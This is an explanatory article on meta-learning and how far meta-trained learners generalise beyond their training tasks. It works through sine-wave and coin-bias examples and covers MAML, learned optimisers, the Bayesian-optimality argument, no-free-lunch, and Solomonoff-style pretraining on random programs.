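# What meta-learning can and cannot learn beyond its training tasks

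## Learning to learn: tasks, inner loops and outer loops

Meta-learning, also called learning to learn, is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on many separate learning problems so that it becomes better at learning new ones. In ordinary machine learning, an engineer picks a learning algorithm, collects data for one problem and fits a model to it, starting from scratch each time. In meta-learning, training improves the algorithm itself, or some part of it. The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that take their own weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as input and predict changes to them.

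Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the appeal of meta-learning with a robot cook. Kitchens differ in their layout and in where pots and spices are kept, and a robot learning from scratch in somebody's home would be slow and possibly dangerous. Meta-learning would train it in many kitchens, with the explicit goal of adapting quickly to the next one. This takes far more data up front, and Beck and colleagues warn that the resulting learning algorithm may be less general because it is fitted to the training kitchens.

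A task is one learning problem, such as learning the layout of a kitchen, estimating the bias of a coin or reconstructing a curve from a few points. The task distribution gives the probability of drawing each task during training, and its support is the set of tasks that can be drawn. In the inner loop, the learner uses data from a single task to adjust its predictions. In the outer loop, a slower optimisation across many tasks adjusts the learner according to how well its inner loop did. The outer loop is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the learner's weights in small steps in the direction that lowers its error.

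### The training objective

Write ω for whatever part of the learner the outer loop can change, and A_ω(D) for the predictor that the learner arrives at after seeing data D. Meta-training looks for the ω that solves

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\big[\, L_T\big(A_\omega(D_T),\, D'_T\big) \,\big]$$

For each task T drawn from the distribution p(T), the learner receives some data D_T. The loss L_T measures the resulting predictor's error on fresh data D'_T from the same task, and the formula averages this loss over tasks. Nobody can compute that average over an infinite family of tasks, so in practice the outer loop estimates it from the tasks it has sampled.

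The learner is tested on fresh data because it could otherwise get a perfect score by memorising D_T. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), the test error on each sampled task serves as the training error of the meta-learning process, so whole tasks play the role that single examples play in ordinary training.

### Four places for the learned part

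The objective doesn't specify what ω is. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) describe most meta-learning methods with one expression, f(x, g(D)), where g turns a task's data D into a task-specific setting and f uses that setting to answer a query x. Methods differ in which of these functions the outer loop learns and which a person fixes in advance.

In MAML, the method that Finn and colleagues introduced (the name stands for model-agnostic meta-learning), the learned part is a network's initial weights, θ. The inner loop is plain gradient descent. For each sampled task i, the network takes a step of size α down the slope of its loss on a handful of examples:

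$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop scores the adjusted weights θ′ on new examples from the same task, adds up the scores over a batch of tasks, and moves the starting point by a step of size β:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i)$$

The second gradient differentiates through the first update, so training favours starting points from which one small step improves predictions a lot, even if the predictions are bad before that step.

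Finn and colleagues tried this on sine waves, a toy problem that researchers have reused since. Each task is one wave, with an amplitude (height) between 0.1 and 5.0 and a phase (sideways shift) between 0 and π. The learner sees a few points with inputs between −5 and 5 and has to predict the rest of the curve. After meta-training with ten points per task, the network could adapt to a new wave from only five. It could predict the whole curve even when all five points lay in one half of the input range, so the initial weights had encoded the periodic shape that the waves share. A second network was trained on the same waves in the ordinary way, and it badly overfitted the five points when it took gradient steps on them. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains why pooling the tasks fails, using a variant in which the phases cover the full circle. The waves then average to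 zero everywhere, so joint training pulls the network towards a flat line, which is no use as a starting point.

In-context learning keeps the network's weights fixed while it works on a task. The task's data are part of the network's input, and only its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing that input, change. For example, a language model given "hello" with "bonjour", "thank you" with "merci", and then "goodbye" alone might continue with the French word. In the notation above, the outer loop has learned the whole predictor f, and g only passes the examples along. The same method works for sine waves. A network receives a series of points from one wave and is trained to predict the height at the next input, and this is repeated with a new wave each time.

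*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the resulting inner algorithm can differ from the outer one in its update procedure and its inductive biases, the preferences that lead a learner to choose one generalisation over another when both fit the data.

A learned optimiser puts the learned part in the step that changes the weights. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a step size and subtracts the result. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced that rule with a small recurrent network, a network with a memory that carries over from one step to the next. It reads the gradient for one weight at a time and outputs the change to make:

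$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \varphi)$$

The outer loop adjusts φ, the optimiser's own weights, to lower the loss summed over an entire training run and averaged over many runs. Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained an optimiser on a tiny digit-recognition network with a single layer of 20 units. It beat the standard hand-designed optimisers on a network with 40 units and on one with two layers. But it stopped working when they made a change that is routine for a human engineer, switching the units' activation function (the simple formula each unit applies to its input) from sigmoid to ReLU.

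An optimiser still needs somebody to define the loss it minimises, whereas a learned update rule also replaces that hand-written loss. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, researchers have traditionally designed the formulas that turn experience into corrections. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) meta-learned such a rule from the complete lifetimes of many agents, each in its own environment. In *disco rl* (2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind scaled up the approach. In their system, DiscoRL, a meta-network takes an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss that the agent learns from. The meta-network starts out random, so the first agents learn from a meaningless rule. The outer loop estimates how well a population of agents performs and adjusts the meta-network to improve the next round of learning.

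### Why language-model pretraining counts as meta-learning

Language models are pretrained without a list of tasks. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of documents. Many of these documents contain small learning problems, such as a glossary that repeats one format, a character whose name appears once and matters for ten pages, or a worksheet of similar sums. A network that picks up the pattern early in a document predicts the later parts better, so the outer loop favours weights that do this.

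Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described pretraining in these terms in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, and called the inner loop "in-context learning". They typically gave the model 10 to 100 worked examples in its input and did not update its weights. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still presents in-context learning as implicit meta-learning with two loops. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) broaden the idea in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They argue that any collection of sequences in which earlier material helps to predict later material will train some kind of in-context learning, including abilities as basic as working out what a pronoun refers to.

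Calling this meta-learning does not settle whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises one it met in training. Brown and colleagues say in a footnote that they use the term only for the two-loop structure and take no position on that question. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments in which models performed a task accurately even though the example answers in the prompt were random, which suggests that the examples served mostly to identify a familiar task. Unlike with the sine waves, no one ever wrote down the task distribution of a body of internet text, so it is hard to establish that a given task lies outside it.

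### Three meanings of "new"

Claims that a system "learns new tasks" can mean three quite different things, and the sine waves make it easy to tell them apart.

Suppose meta-training included a wave with amplitude 2 and phase 1. Predicting further points on that wave is ordinary generalisation, because they are new data from a known task.

A wave with amplitude 3.7 and phase 0.4 that did not come up in training is a new task from the same distribution. Amplitude and phase vary continuously, so the same wave almost never appears twice. Almost every standard test of meta-learning uses new tasks of this kind. A learner can still fail such a test through what Hospedales and colleagues call "meta-overfitting", in which it fits its training tasks so tightly that it does poorly on new ones. They report that this is common when the training tasks are few. But the test is easier than it sounds, because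 a problem can be new to the inner loop and familiar to the outer loop, as *From Frege to chatGPT* observes about a similar case.

A wave with amplitude 8 is an out-of-distribution task because the training tasks are drawn only from amplitudes up to 5.0. In *Meta-Learning and Universality*, Finn and Levine (2017) tested out-of-distribution waves with amplitudes from 5 to 10 and phases from π to 2π.

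A task's distance from the training tasks is hard to measure on a single scale. *Model of Models* (2026) compared MAML with MoM, a system that uses a task's data to generate a small specialist network for it. As the amplitude of the waves moved past the training range, MoM's error rose about tenfold per band but stayed 30 to 250 times lower than MAML's, whose inner gradient steps eventually diverged. The frequency had been constant throughout training, so changing it produced shapes that were new to both systems, whereas changing the amplitude had only stretched familiar ones. Both systems failed on the new frequencies, and MoM's error was larger than MAML's and larger than if it had guessed the average height every time.

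### Blind selection

The outer loop selects learners by their scores on the training tasks, so a task that never comes up in training has no effect on the selection. A different search method would not change this. Gradient descent follows the slope of the score and evolutionary methods compare scores directly, but both use scores from the same tasks.

One sine-wave learner might work out the amplitude and phase from its ten points and draw the wave. Another might do the same but cut off any prediction above 5 or below −5. Both are perfect on every wave in the training range, so the objective has the same value for each and gives the outer loop no basis for selecting one over the other. At amplitude 8, the first is still perfect, but the second flattens every peak. Which learner training produces depends on factors other than the scores, such as the architecture, the random starting weights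 and the path the optimiser takes.

Despite this blindness, some learners succeed on unfamiliar tasks by a wide margin. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained an optimiser for 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks, using 8-by-8-pixel images. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than the networks used in meta-training, and was competitive with AdamW, a widely used hand-designed optimiser that they had tuned. Similarly, Oh and colleagues discovered the DiscoRL rule on Atari games, and it performed well when they used it, unchanged, to train agents in other families of games with very different observations and actions.

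When a learner succeeds on a task outside its training distribution, where did the necessary knowledge come from?

One answer is that the training tasks set the limit. On this view, even a perfectly meta-trained learner is only the Bayes-optimal predictor for its task distribution, meaning it has the lowest expected loss on tasks drawn from that distribution. Any success on tasks outside the distribution must then come from structure that the training tasks already contained or that someone built into the learner.

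A rival answer is that sufficiently varied tasks are enough. No collection of special tricks would score well on all of them, so the outer loop would find a general way of learning that also works on tasks outside the set. DiscoRL gives this some support, since its rules improved as Oh and colleagues added more environments and made them more diverse.

The remaining answer is that the architecture supplies what the training tasks lack. MAML's inner loop, for example, is gradient descent whatever the task, so it can keep reducing error on unfamiliar data, though a good result isn't guaranteed. Celo2 fits this answer better than the previous one. VeLO, an earlier learned optimiser, was meta-trained for 4,000 TPU-months on thousands of diverse tasks but failed to generalise to models above 600 million parameters. Moudgil and colleagues got further with four tasks. They credit much of this to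 rescaling the optimiser's output to a standard size at every step, though they also augmented the training tasks. A similar design would work for the sine waves. A learner built so that its predictions double whenever its data double will treat a wave of amplitude 8 as a wave of amplitude 4 at twice the size, so it can predict the larger wave correctly without training on amplitudes above 5.

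## The view that meta-learning captures only the structure of its training tasks

The claim that training tasks limit what a meta-learner can learn rests on a proof about average loss. Under log loss, the learner with the lowest average loss over the training tasks applies Bayes' rule, with the task distribution as its prior (its probabilities before seeing any data). Bayes' rule can shift probability between the possibilities in the prior but can't add new ones. A perfectly meta-trained learner therefore only identifies which of its training tasks it has been given, as fast as the data allow.

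### Why the best learner is Bayesian

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument for networks that learn in context. The learner reads a sequence of observations from one task, such as coin flips, and before each one assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Its log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it was 0.01.

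These losses add up along the sequence, so the total for a sequence x is −log q(x), where q(x) is the product of the learner's predictions. Meta-training draws a task T with probability p(T) and then draws x from that task. The expected loss is

$$L(q) = \sum_T p(T) \sum_x p(x \mid T)\,\big[-\log q(x)\big]$$

The learner sees x but never sees T, so the term in brackets is the same for every task. Summing over tasks first gives

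$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x), \qquad p(x) = \sum_T p(T)\,p(x \mid T)$$

Here p(x) is the probability of the sequence for somebody who doesn't know which task produced it. Adding and subtracting log p(x) splits the loss in two:

$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first part doesn't contain q, so no learner can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The best learner therefore has q(x) = p(x), and any other learner's loss exceeds the minimum by this divergence.

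Turning p(x) into a prediction for the next observation gives

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_T p(T \mid x_{<t})\,p(x_t \mid T, x_{<t}), \qquad p(T \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(T)\,p(x_{<t} \mid T)$$

This is the Bayesian posterior predictive. It averages the predictions that are right for each task, weighting each by the task's probability given the data so far. A task with p(T) = 0 starts with zero weight, and the multiplication on the right keeps it at zero as data arrive.

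The excess loss can also be split by time step:

$$L(q) - L(p) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\Big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The expectation is taken over the histories that training tasks produce, so departing from the Bayesian answer on a given history raises the expected loss in proportion to how often that history occurs in training.

The network can learn to follow Bayes' rule by fitting the frequencies in its training data, without having the rule programmed in. Among the training sequences that begin with seven heads, the share that came from each kind of coin is the posterior probability of that kind. The proof assumes that the network can represent the optimum and that training finds it, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption.

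### How close trained networks come

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) checked the theory on 14 families of tasks simple enough to have a known Bayes-optimal solution. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts. The learners were LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, and each task lasted 20 steps.

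For coins with a bias anywhere between 0 and 1, training reduced the divergence between the optimal predictions and the network's, summed over the 20 flips, from 3.178 to 0.006 nats. Across all ten prediction families, the divergence after training was between 0.001 and 0.066 nats. On the bandits, the gap in reward shrank by a factor of roughly 20 to 40.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the two kinds of learner. A Bayesian coin predictor needs to store only the number of heads and the number of tails. The researchers trained a small network to translate one learner's internal states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states led to the same predictions. Translating from the meta-trained network to the Bayesian learner worked almost perfectly, but the reverse was less accurate. They suspect that the meta-trained network stores more than it needs.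 Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but the network may represent them differently because training doesn't reward it for merging them.

Being able to translate the states would be weak evidence if the predictions didn't also match, because on the bandit tasks the states of untrained networks could be translated about as well as those of trained ones. This is probably because even a random recurrent network retains some information about all its inputs.

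The order in which a learner picks up the structure of a problem is another kind of evidence. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) compared ordinary networks learning a single problem with meta-trained LSTMs learning the same kind of problem. In linear regression, an ordinary network learns the strongest components of the relationship first. Making a component 50 times weaker increased the time needed to learn it by a factor of about 9 for the ordinary network, but only 1.05 for the meta-trained one. On curves built from five frequencies, the ordinary network took 6.4 times as long to learn the highest frequency as the lowest, while the meta-trained network took 1.5 times as long. Exact Bayesian inference on these problems also learns all the components together. An LSTM trained on just one regression problem still learned in stages, so the architecture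 doesn't explain the difference.

The outer loop learned in its own order. On the curves, early in meta-training, the inner learner could handle low frequencies but not high ones. In linear regression, it handled the weaker components better than the stronger ones. So the inner learner's tendencies came from the family of tasks and did not copy how gradient descent learns.

Most of this evidence concerns tasks from the training distribution, where rival theories also predict good performance. In one test outside that distribution, Rabinowitz found that a network meta-trained on curves containing only the third, fourth and fifth frequencies did not fit any others, however plainly they appeared in the data. A Bayesian learner whose prior excluded those other frequencies would do the same.

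### Two coins

A small example shows how harmful this can be. Suppose every coin in training lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7, and the two kinds are equally common. The odds that a given coin is a 0.7 coin start at 1 to 1. Each head multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same number.

Now give the optimal learner a coin that lands heads with probability 0.95. Ten flips bring 9.5 heads and half a tail on average, a lead of nine, which puts the odds at (7/3)⁹, about 2,050 to 1 in favour of 0.7. The learner then goes on predicting heads with probability 0.7, and more flips only make it surer. Compared with a predictor that knows the true bias, each flip costs it

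$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.7} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.3} = 0.2901 - 0.0896 = 0.2005 \text{ nats}$$

Over 1,000 flips, that comes to 200.5 nats. The early flips, when the learner is still ruling out the 0.3 coin, add another ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, for a total of about 201.

A learner with a uniform prior, under which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). This amounts to treating all 1,001 possible numbers of heads in 1,000 flips as equally likely, which costs ln 1,001 = 6.91 nats. A predictor that knows the bias also has to pay for not knowing the number of heads in advance, and its average cost is the entropy of that number:

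$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \times 1000 \times 0.95 \times 0.05) \approx 3.35 \text{ nats}$$

Both predictors assign the same probability to every order of the same heads and tails, so the loss due to order cancels when their losses are subtracted. The uniform learner's excess loss over the entire run is 6.91 − 3.35, or about 3.6 nats.

The same calculations for other coins give these averages:

| Coin's probability of heads | Excess loss of the two-coin learner over 1,000 flips (nats) | Excess loss of the uniform-prior learner (nats) |
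|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (a training coin) | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 201 | 3.6 |

The fair coin shows that an unfamiliar task can lie between the training tasks. Its bias of 0.5 is midway between those of the training coins, yet the two-coin learner handles it badly. The learner's prediction swings between 0.3 and 0.7 as heads or tails take the lead, and rarely stays near 0.5.

The uniform learner and the other one both apply Bayes' rule without error and differ only in their priors. An engineer could get the uniform learner from the same network and the same outer loop by training on coins of every bias, as Mikulik and colleagues did.

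### Wrong priors and missing training signals

Learners can fail on unfamiliar tasks for two different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

The two-coin learner has the wrong prior. Its training coins could produce any sequence of heads and tails, including 950 heads in 1,000 flips, so the training objective defines an optimal prediction after that sequence, which is 0.7. More training or a larger network would only bring the network's prediction closer to 0.7. Unless the training tasks change, the network can do well on the 0.95 coin only if it falls short of the training optimum.

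Suppose the coin lands on its edge. Neither training coin ever does this, so the history has probability zero under p. Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero, and the history's term in the excess loss has a weight of zero. What the network predicts next therefore doesn't affect its training score, and is determined by the architecture and the optimiser. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about any combination of input and memory state that never occurred in training, and specifically mention sequences longer than the training ones. Networks can still do well in such cases. Those that Mikulik and colleagues trained on 20-step tasks continued to behave sensibly up to 30 steps, although the training score didn't depend on the extra steps.

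The sine wave of amplitude 8 is also a case where training provides no signal, provided its points have no noise, because a point at height 7 has probability zero in training. In such cases, a built-in constraint such as a symmetry can determine the answer without worsening the training score.

### Why meta-learning works at all

On this view, meta-trained learners are useful because they are narrow. On a coin with bias 0.7, the two-coin learner loses 0.7 nats and the uniform learner loses 2.8, because the uniform learner assigns probability to biases that never come up.

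This trade-off holds generally. The mixture p(x) is a sum that includes the term p(T)p(x | T), so it can't be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms gives a limit on the optimal learner's total excess loss on any task T:

$$\log p(x \mid T) - \log p(x) \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{p(T)}$$

The limit is ln 2 for two equally likely coins and ln 100, or 4.6 nats, for 100 equally likely tasks. The limit doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, so the average excess per observation falls towards zero. For a task outside the training distribution, p(T) is zero, so the formula sets no finite limit on the excess.

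Prior probabilities add up to one, so a better guarantee on some tasks means a worse one on others. Meta-training puts all the prior probability on tasks like those it samples. Ortega and colleagues describe meta-training as a search for an algorithm tailored to a class of tasks. In Rabinowitz's experiments, meta-trained networks learned a linear regression from about a thousandth of the examples ordinary networks needed.

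The outer loop is still a general learning process. Gradient descent on a long record of flips from the 0.95 coin would soon move the network's prediction to 0.95, but a network with frozen weights can't be updated this way. The specialised inner learner does better than the outer loop on familiar tasks, but only the outer loop, which is slower, can revise the prior.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

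People who hold this view sometimes appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for supervised learning in 1996. For example, if four objects each have a hidden label, yes or no, there are 16 ways to label them. Once a learner has seen three of the labels, two labellings remain possible, and they differ on the fourth object. If all 16 were equally likely at the start, the fourth label is equally likely to be yes or no, and no learning algorithm can be right more than half the time on average. The theorem extends this to any number of objects. Averaged over all possible labellings, every algorithm does equally well on the objects it hasn't seen. The corresponding claim for meta-learning is that if every conceivable task is equally likely, good results on the training tasks carry no information about other tasks.

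That condition makes the theorem much weaker support for the view than it seems. Giving all labellings the same probability is equivalent to assuming that a fair coin flip decided each label. Almost all such labellings have no pattern, but the tasks people care about do. For example, nearby points tend to have similar temperatures, and the same few physical laws apply in every kitchen. A learner that favours simple patterns will do worse than chance on some patternless tasks, but hardly anyone will need it to solve one. The theorem therefore allows for a learner that does well on almost every task that arises in the world, including many that were absent from its training. Advocates of universal priors over all computable patterns hope for such a learner.

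The theorem also gives no reason to favour training tasks over other sources of knowledge. It implies that a learner needs some assumption to generalise, which an engineer can supply just as well through the architecture. All three answers about where the knowledge comes from are consistent with this.

Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that all tasks are equally likely. Generalising out of distribution is impossible without assumptions about the task, because the test data could be unrelated to the training data. Arjovsky doubts that meta-learning can get around this for many important problems. Meta-learning treats whole environments as samples from one larger distribution, so that it can reuse the methods that work for ordinary samples. But a meta-learner may have data from very few environments, while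 an image classifier may have millions of examples. With so few environments, the data can't make up for a poor prior about how they relate to each other.

One example in the thesis is working out whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Two environments can be enough to tell, but only if the learner assumes that the link from cause to effect is the same in both. A good architecture limits what each environment can look like but doesn't specify what the environments have in common. Arjovsky grants that with enough environments the prior would stop mattering, as long as the new ones came from the same distribution as the old.

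### What recent bounds say about shifted tasks

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) divides the average squared error of learners that predict numbers into two parts. The first, the "Bayes gap", is the distance between the trained network and the Bayes-optimal predictor. For a simplified transformer, the paper proves that this gap shrinks as the number and length of the pretraining sequences grow. The second is the uncertainty that remains for the Bayes-optimal predictor, which only more examples of the task at hand can reduce, however good the pretraining.

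Their pretraining data mix several types of task, such as linear and non-linear regression. The extra error from not yet knowing which type is in play has a term proportional to

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,e^{-Dk/2}$$

where α is the share of pretraining tasks that belong to the right type, k is the number of examples seen so far, and D reflects how easy the types are to tell apart. The exponential makes identification fast. In their experiments with a transformer of the GPT-2 design, about three examples were often enough. But the fraction in front is 1 when the right type makes up half of pretraining and 99 when it makes up one in a hundred, and it grows without limit as α approaches zero. The promise of quick adaptation covers only types of task that pretraining included.

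Wakayama and Suzuki also prove a limited result about distribution shift. When the inputs change between pretraining and use, the Bayes gap grows by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the old and new inputs, provided the tasks still come from the same distribution. The theorem would cover familiar curves sampled at unfamiliar points, but not a coin with a new bias.

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, does let the tasks change. The quantity of interest is how much reward an agent loses in going from its training environments to a different set. Liu's upper limit on this loss is a sum of three terms, the first of which is

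$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,D(P\,\|\,Q)}{(1-\gamma)^2}}$$

P and Q are the distributions of training and target environments, D is the KL divergence, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. This term doesn't depend on the number of training tasks, so collecting more tasks from the same distribution leaves it unchanged. The second term covers the agent's dependence on the particular environments it trained in, and it shrinks as their number grows. The third term reflects the uncertainty of adapting to any one task and doesn't vanish even with unlimited training tasks.

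This agrees with the coin example, where millions more 0.3 and 0.7 coins would not help with the 0.95 coin. But an upper limit on the loss doesn't prove that any loss will occur, and this one can be very loose. The divergence is positive even when the target environments are a subset of the training ones, where a well-trained agent may lose nothing. Liu derives a separate limit for that case, which suggests that adding training tasks only weakly related to the target helps little.

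### Trained networks are never exactly optimal

The proof describes a perfect learner, which no real network is, but this hardly matters for histories that are common in training. The excess loss equals the average divergence from the Bayesian answer, so a network with a small excess loss must stay close to that answer most of the time. A total excess of 0.006 nats over 20 flips allows very little divergence.

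The objection is stronger for rare histories. If a network is trained on 20-flip sequences from the 0.3 and 0.7 coins, only about one training sequence in 260 contains 19 or more heads. If the network predicted a further head with probability 0.95 after such a run, where the optimal answer is 0.7, the mistake would add 0.32 nats to its loss each time. Averaged over all sequences, that is about 0.001 nats, which is less than the error Mikulik and colleagues measured in their trained coin predictor. So a network could look almost perfectly Bayesian in training and still treat the 0.95 coin sensibly. With 1,000 flips, the training score has no practical influence on what the network predicts after 950 heads, since a training coin would produce that many less than once in 10⁸⁷ sequences. The loss of 201 nats applies to the optimal learner, and a real network might do better or worse.

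Rabinowitz's networks did better in one case. When the strengths of the components in the training regressions all lay within a fixed range, the networks learned weaker components as quickly and as well as those within the range. An exact Bayesian learner would have given these weaker components no probability. The networks fell further and further short on components stronger than almost any in training.

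A learner that falls short of the best possible training score can even do better on new tasks. If training uses only 50 coins, the learner with the best possible training score expects every coin to have one of those 50 biases. A network that also allows for biases in between scores slightly worse in training but better on a new coin. How many training tasks networks need before they generalise in this way is an empirical question.

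None of this contradicts the view, which holds that training gives no reason to expect a learner to succeed outside its task distribution, but allows that it might. That makes the view hard to refute, because a supporter can credit any surprising success to the architecture or to structure that the old and new tasks turned out to share. For a fair test, researchers would need to specify that shared structure before running the experiment. Ortega and colleagues wrote that they knew of no adequate formal language for describing the structure of a class of tasks or for deciding whether two classes are similar.

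## The view that broad enough training tasks can produce a general learner

The two-coin learner fails on the 0.95 coin because its training coins had only two biases, and training on coins of every bias would fix that. Some researchers propose the same fix for meta-learning in general, arguing that its limits come from narrow task distributions and not from meta-learning itself. Bayes' rule can't add possibilities that the prior left out, so they would include them all from the start by drawing training tasks from a distribution that gives some probability to every pattern a computer can produce.

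### A prior over all programs

Ray Solomonoff proposed such a distribution in 1964. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. A particular program p that is ℓ(p) bits long comes up with probability 2 to the power −ℓ(p), so every program has a chance and short programs have the best chance. The probability that the machine's output begins with the sequence x is

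$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with this prior. It drops every program whose output doesn't match the data so far, then predicts using a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

Now suppose that some program T generates the data, perhaps using random numbers, as a simulated coin would. Write P_T(x) for the probability that T produces x. There is a chance of 2 to the power −ℓ(T) that the coin flips begin by spelling out T, after which the universal machine behaves exactly like T. M(x) therefore can't fall far below P_T(x). This property is known as dominance, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives it with its constant:

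$$M(x) \ge 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P_T(x)$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on loss:

$$-\ln M(x) - \big(-\ln P_T(x)\big) \;\le\; \ell(T)\ln 2$$

The left side is the learner's total excess loss over a predictor that knows the source. The right side depends only on the length of T, so the same bound holds however long the sequence is. This is the log 1/p(T) bound from the Bayesian argument, except that p(T) is now above zero for every source that a program can simulate.

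If a program for the 0.95 coin takes 100 bits, the total excess loss is at most 69.3 nats over any number of flips. The two-coin learner's excess loss passes that limit within about 350 flips and keeps growing.

When the source is a program that outputs one fixed sequence of bits, dominance also limits the number of mistakes. A mistake here means giving the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, and each one at least halves M(x). M(x) starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 2^−N for an N-bit program, so the learner makes at most N mistakes.

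The previous section derived that a perfectly meta-trained learner reproduces the distribution of its training sequences. If those sequences were the outputs of random programs, the learner would make the same predictions as M, and its total excess loss would be finite on every computable source. Meta-learning could therefore, in principle, produce a general learner, even though it captures only its training distribution.

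### Training networks on random programs

Nobody can compute M exactly, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general method can identify them all. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on a cut-down version. They wrote a small programming language, BrainPhoque, whose seven instructions move a pointer along a memory tape, raise or lower the number under it, jump to another part of the program, or copy the number to the output. They sampled random programs and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and an output limit of 256 symbols.

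Most random programs do nothing interesting. The researchers raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold by changing how likely the sampler was to pick each instruction. They proved that, under mild conditions, the full, unlimited distribution remains universal after such reweighting as long as every program still has a positive probability.

They trained five kinds of network to predict the next symbol: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, two kinds of recurrent network with an external memory, and transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They trained each kind in three sizes, for 500,000 updates with 128 sequences per update.

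Besides training networks on program outputs, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained separate networks on two simpler families of sequences. In one, the probability of the next bit depended on a varying number of preceding bits. An optimal predictor for this family is known, and the largest transformer and largest LSTM matched it. The other mixed 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and the largest transformer did best. On the program outputs, larger networks had lower loss, and all of them had lower loss than a loose upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction. Outputs of longer programs were harder to predict.

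All of those results concern tasks from the training distribution. In the test relevant to generality, networks trained only on program outputs were given the two simpler families. Transformers gained a little accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the bit sequences. Both were compared with random guessing, so the results are evidence of some transferable knowledge but not of a general learner.

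The networks also had trouble with sequences longer than the 256 symbols used in training. At 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, while LSTMs coped better. This is a serious shortfall because the appeal of Solomonoff's bound is that the loss stays limited however long the sequence is. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction. They also point out that random programs rarely resemble the tasks people want done, whereas the text used to train language models was written by people and matches those tasks well.

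### From random programs to natural data

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tried a different generator and tested it on real data. Random characters contain nothing to learn, but passing them through randomly initialised neural networks adds structure, such as recurring characters and fragments. A transformer trained only on the resulting strings predicted six simple datasets better than chance. On some, it beat a standard method that predicts each character from the few before it. Larger models did better, and further training on real data went faster than training from scratch.

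Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, found that a network learns poorly from programs drawn from a fixed distribution. They used a language much like BrainPhoque and compared two ways of choosing programs. One sampled them at random, with shorter programs more likely. The other used a second network, the generator, which learned to write programs useful to the network being trained.

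Cowsik and colleagues rewarded the generator for programs whose outputs would change the learner's weights in roughly the same direction as its recent progress. Programs the learner had mastered received little reward because they barely changed the weights, and noise received little because it changed them in unrelated directions. Rewarding outputs for being hard to predict would have encouraged the generator to insert random bytes, which teach the learner nothing.

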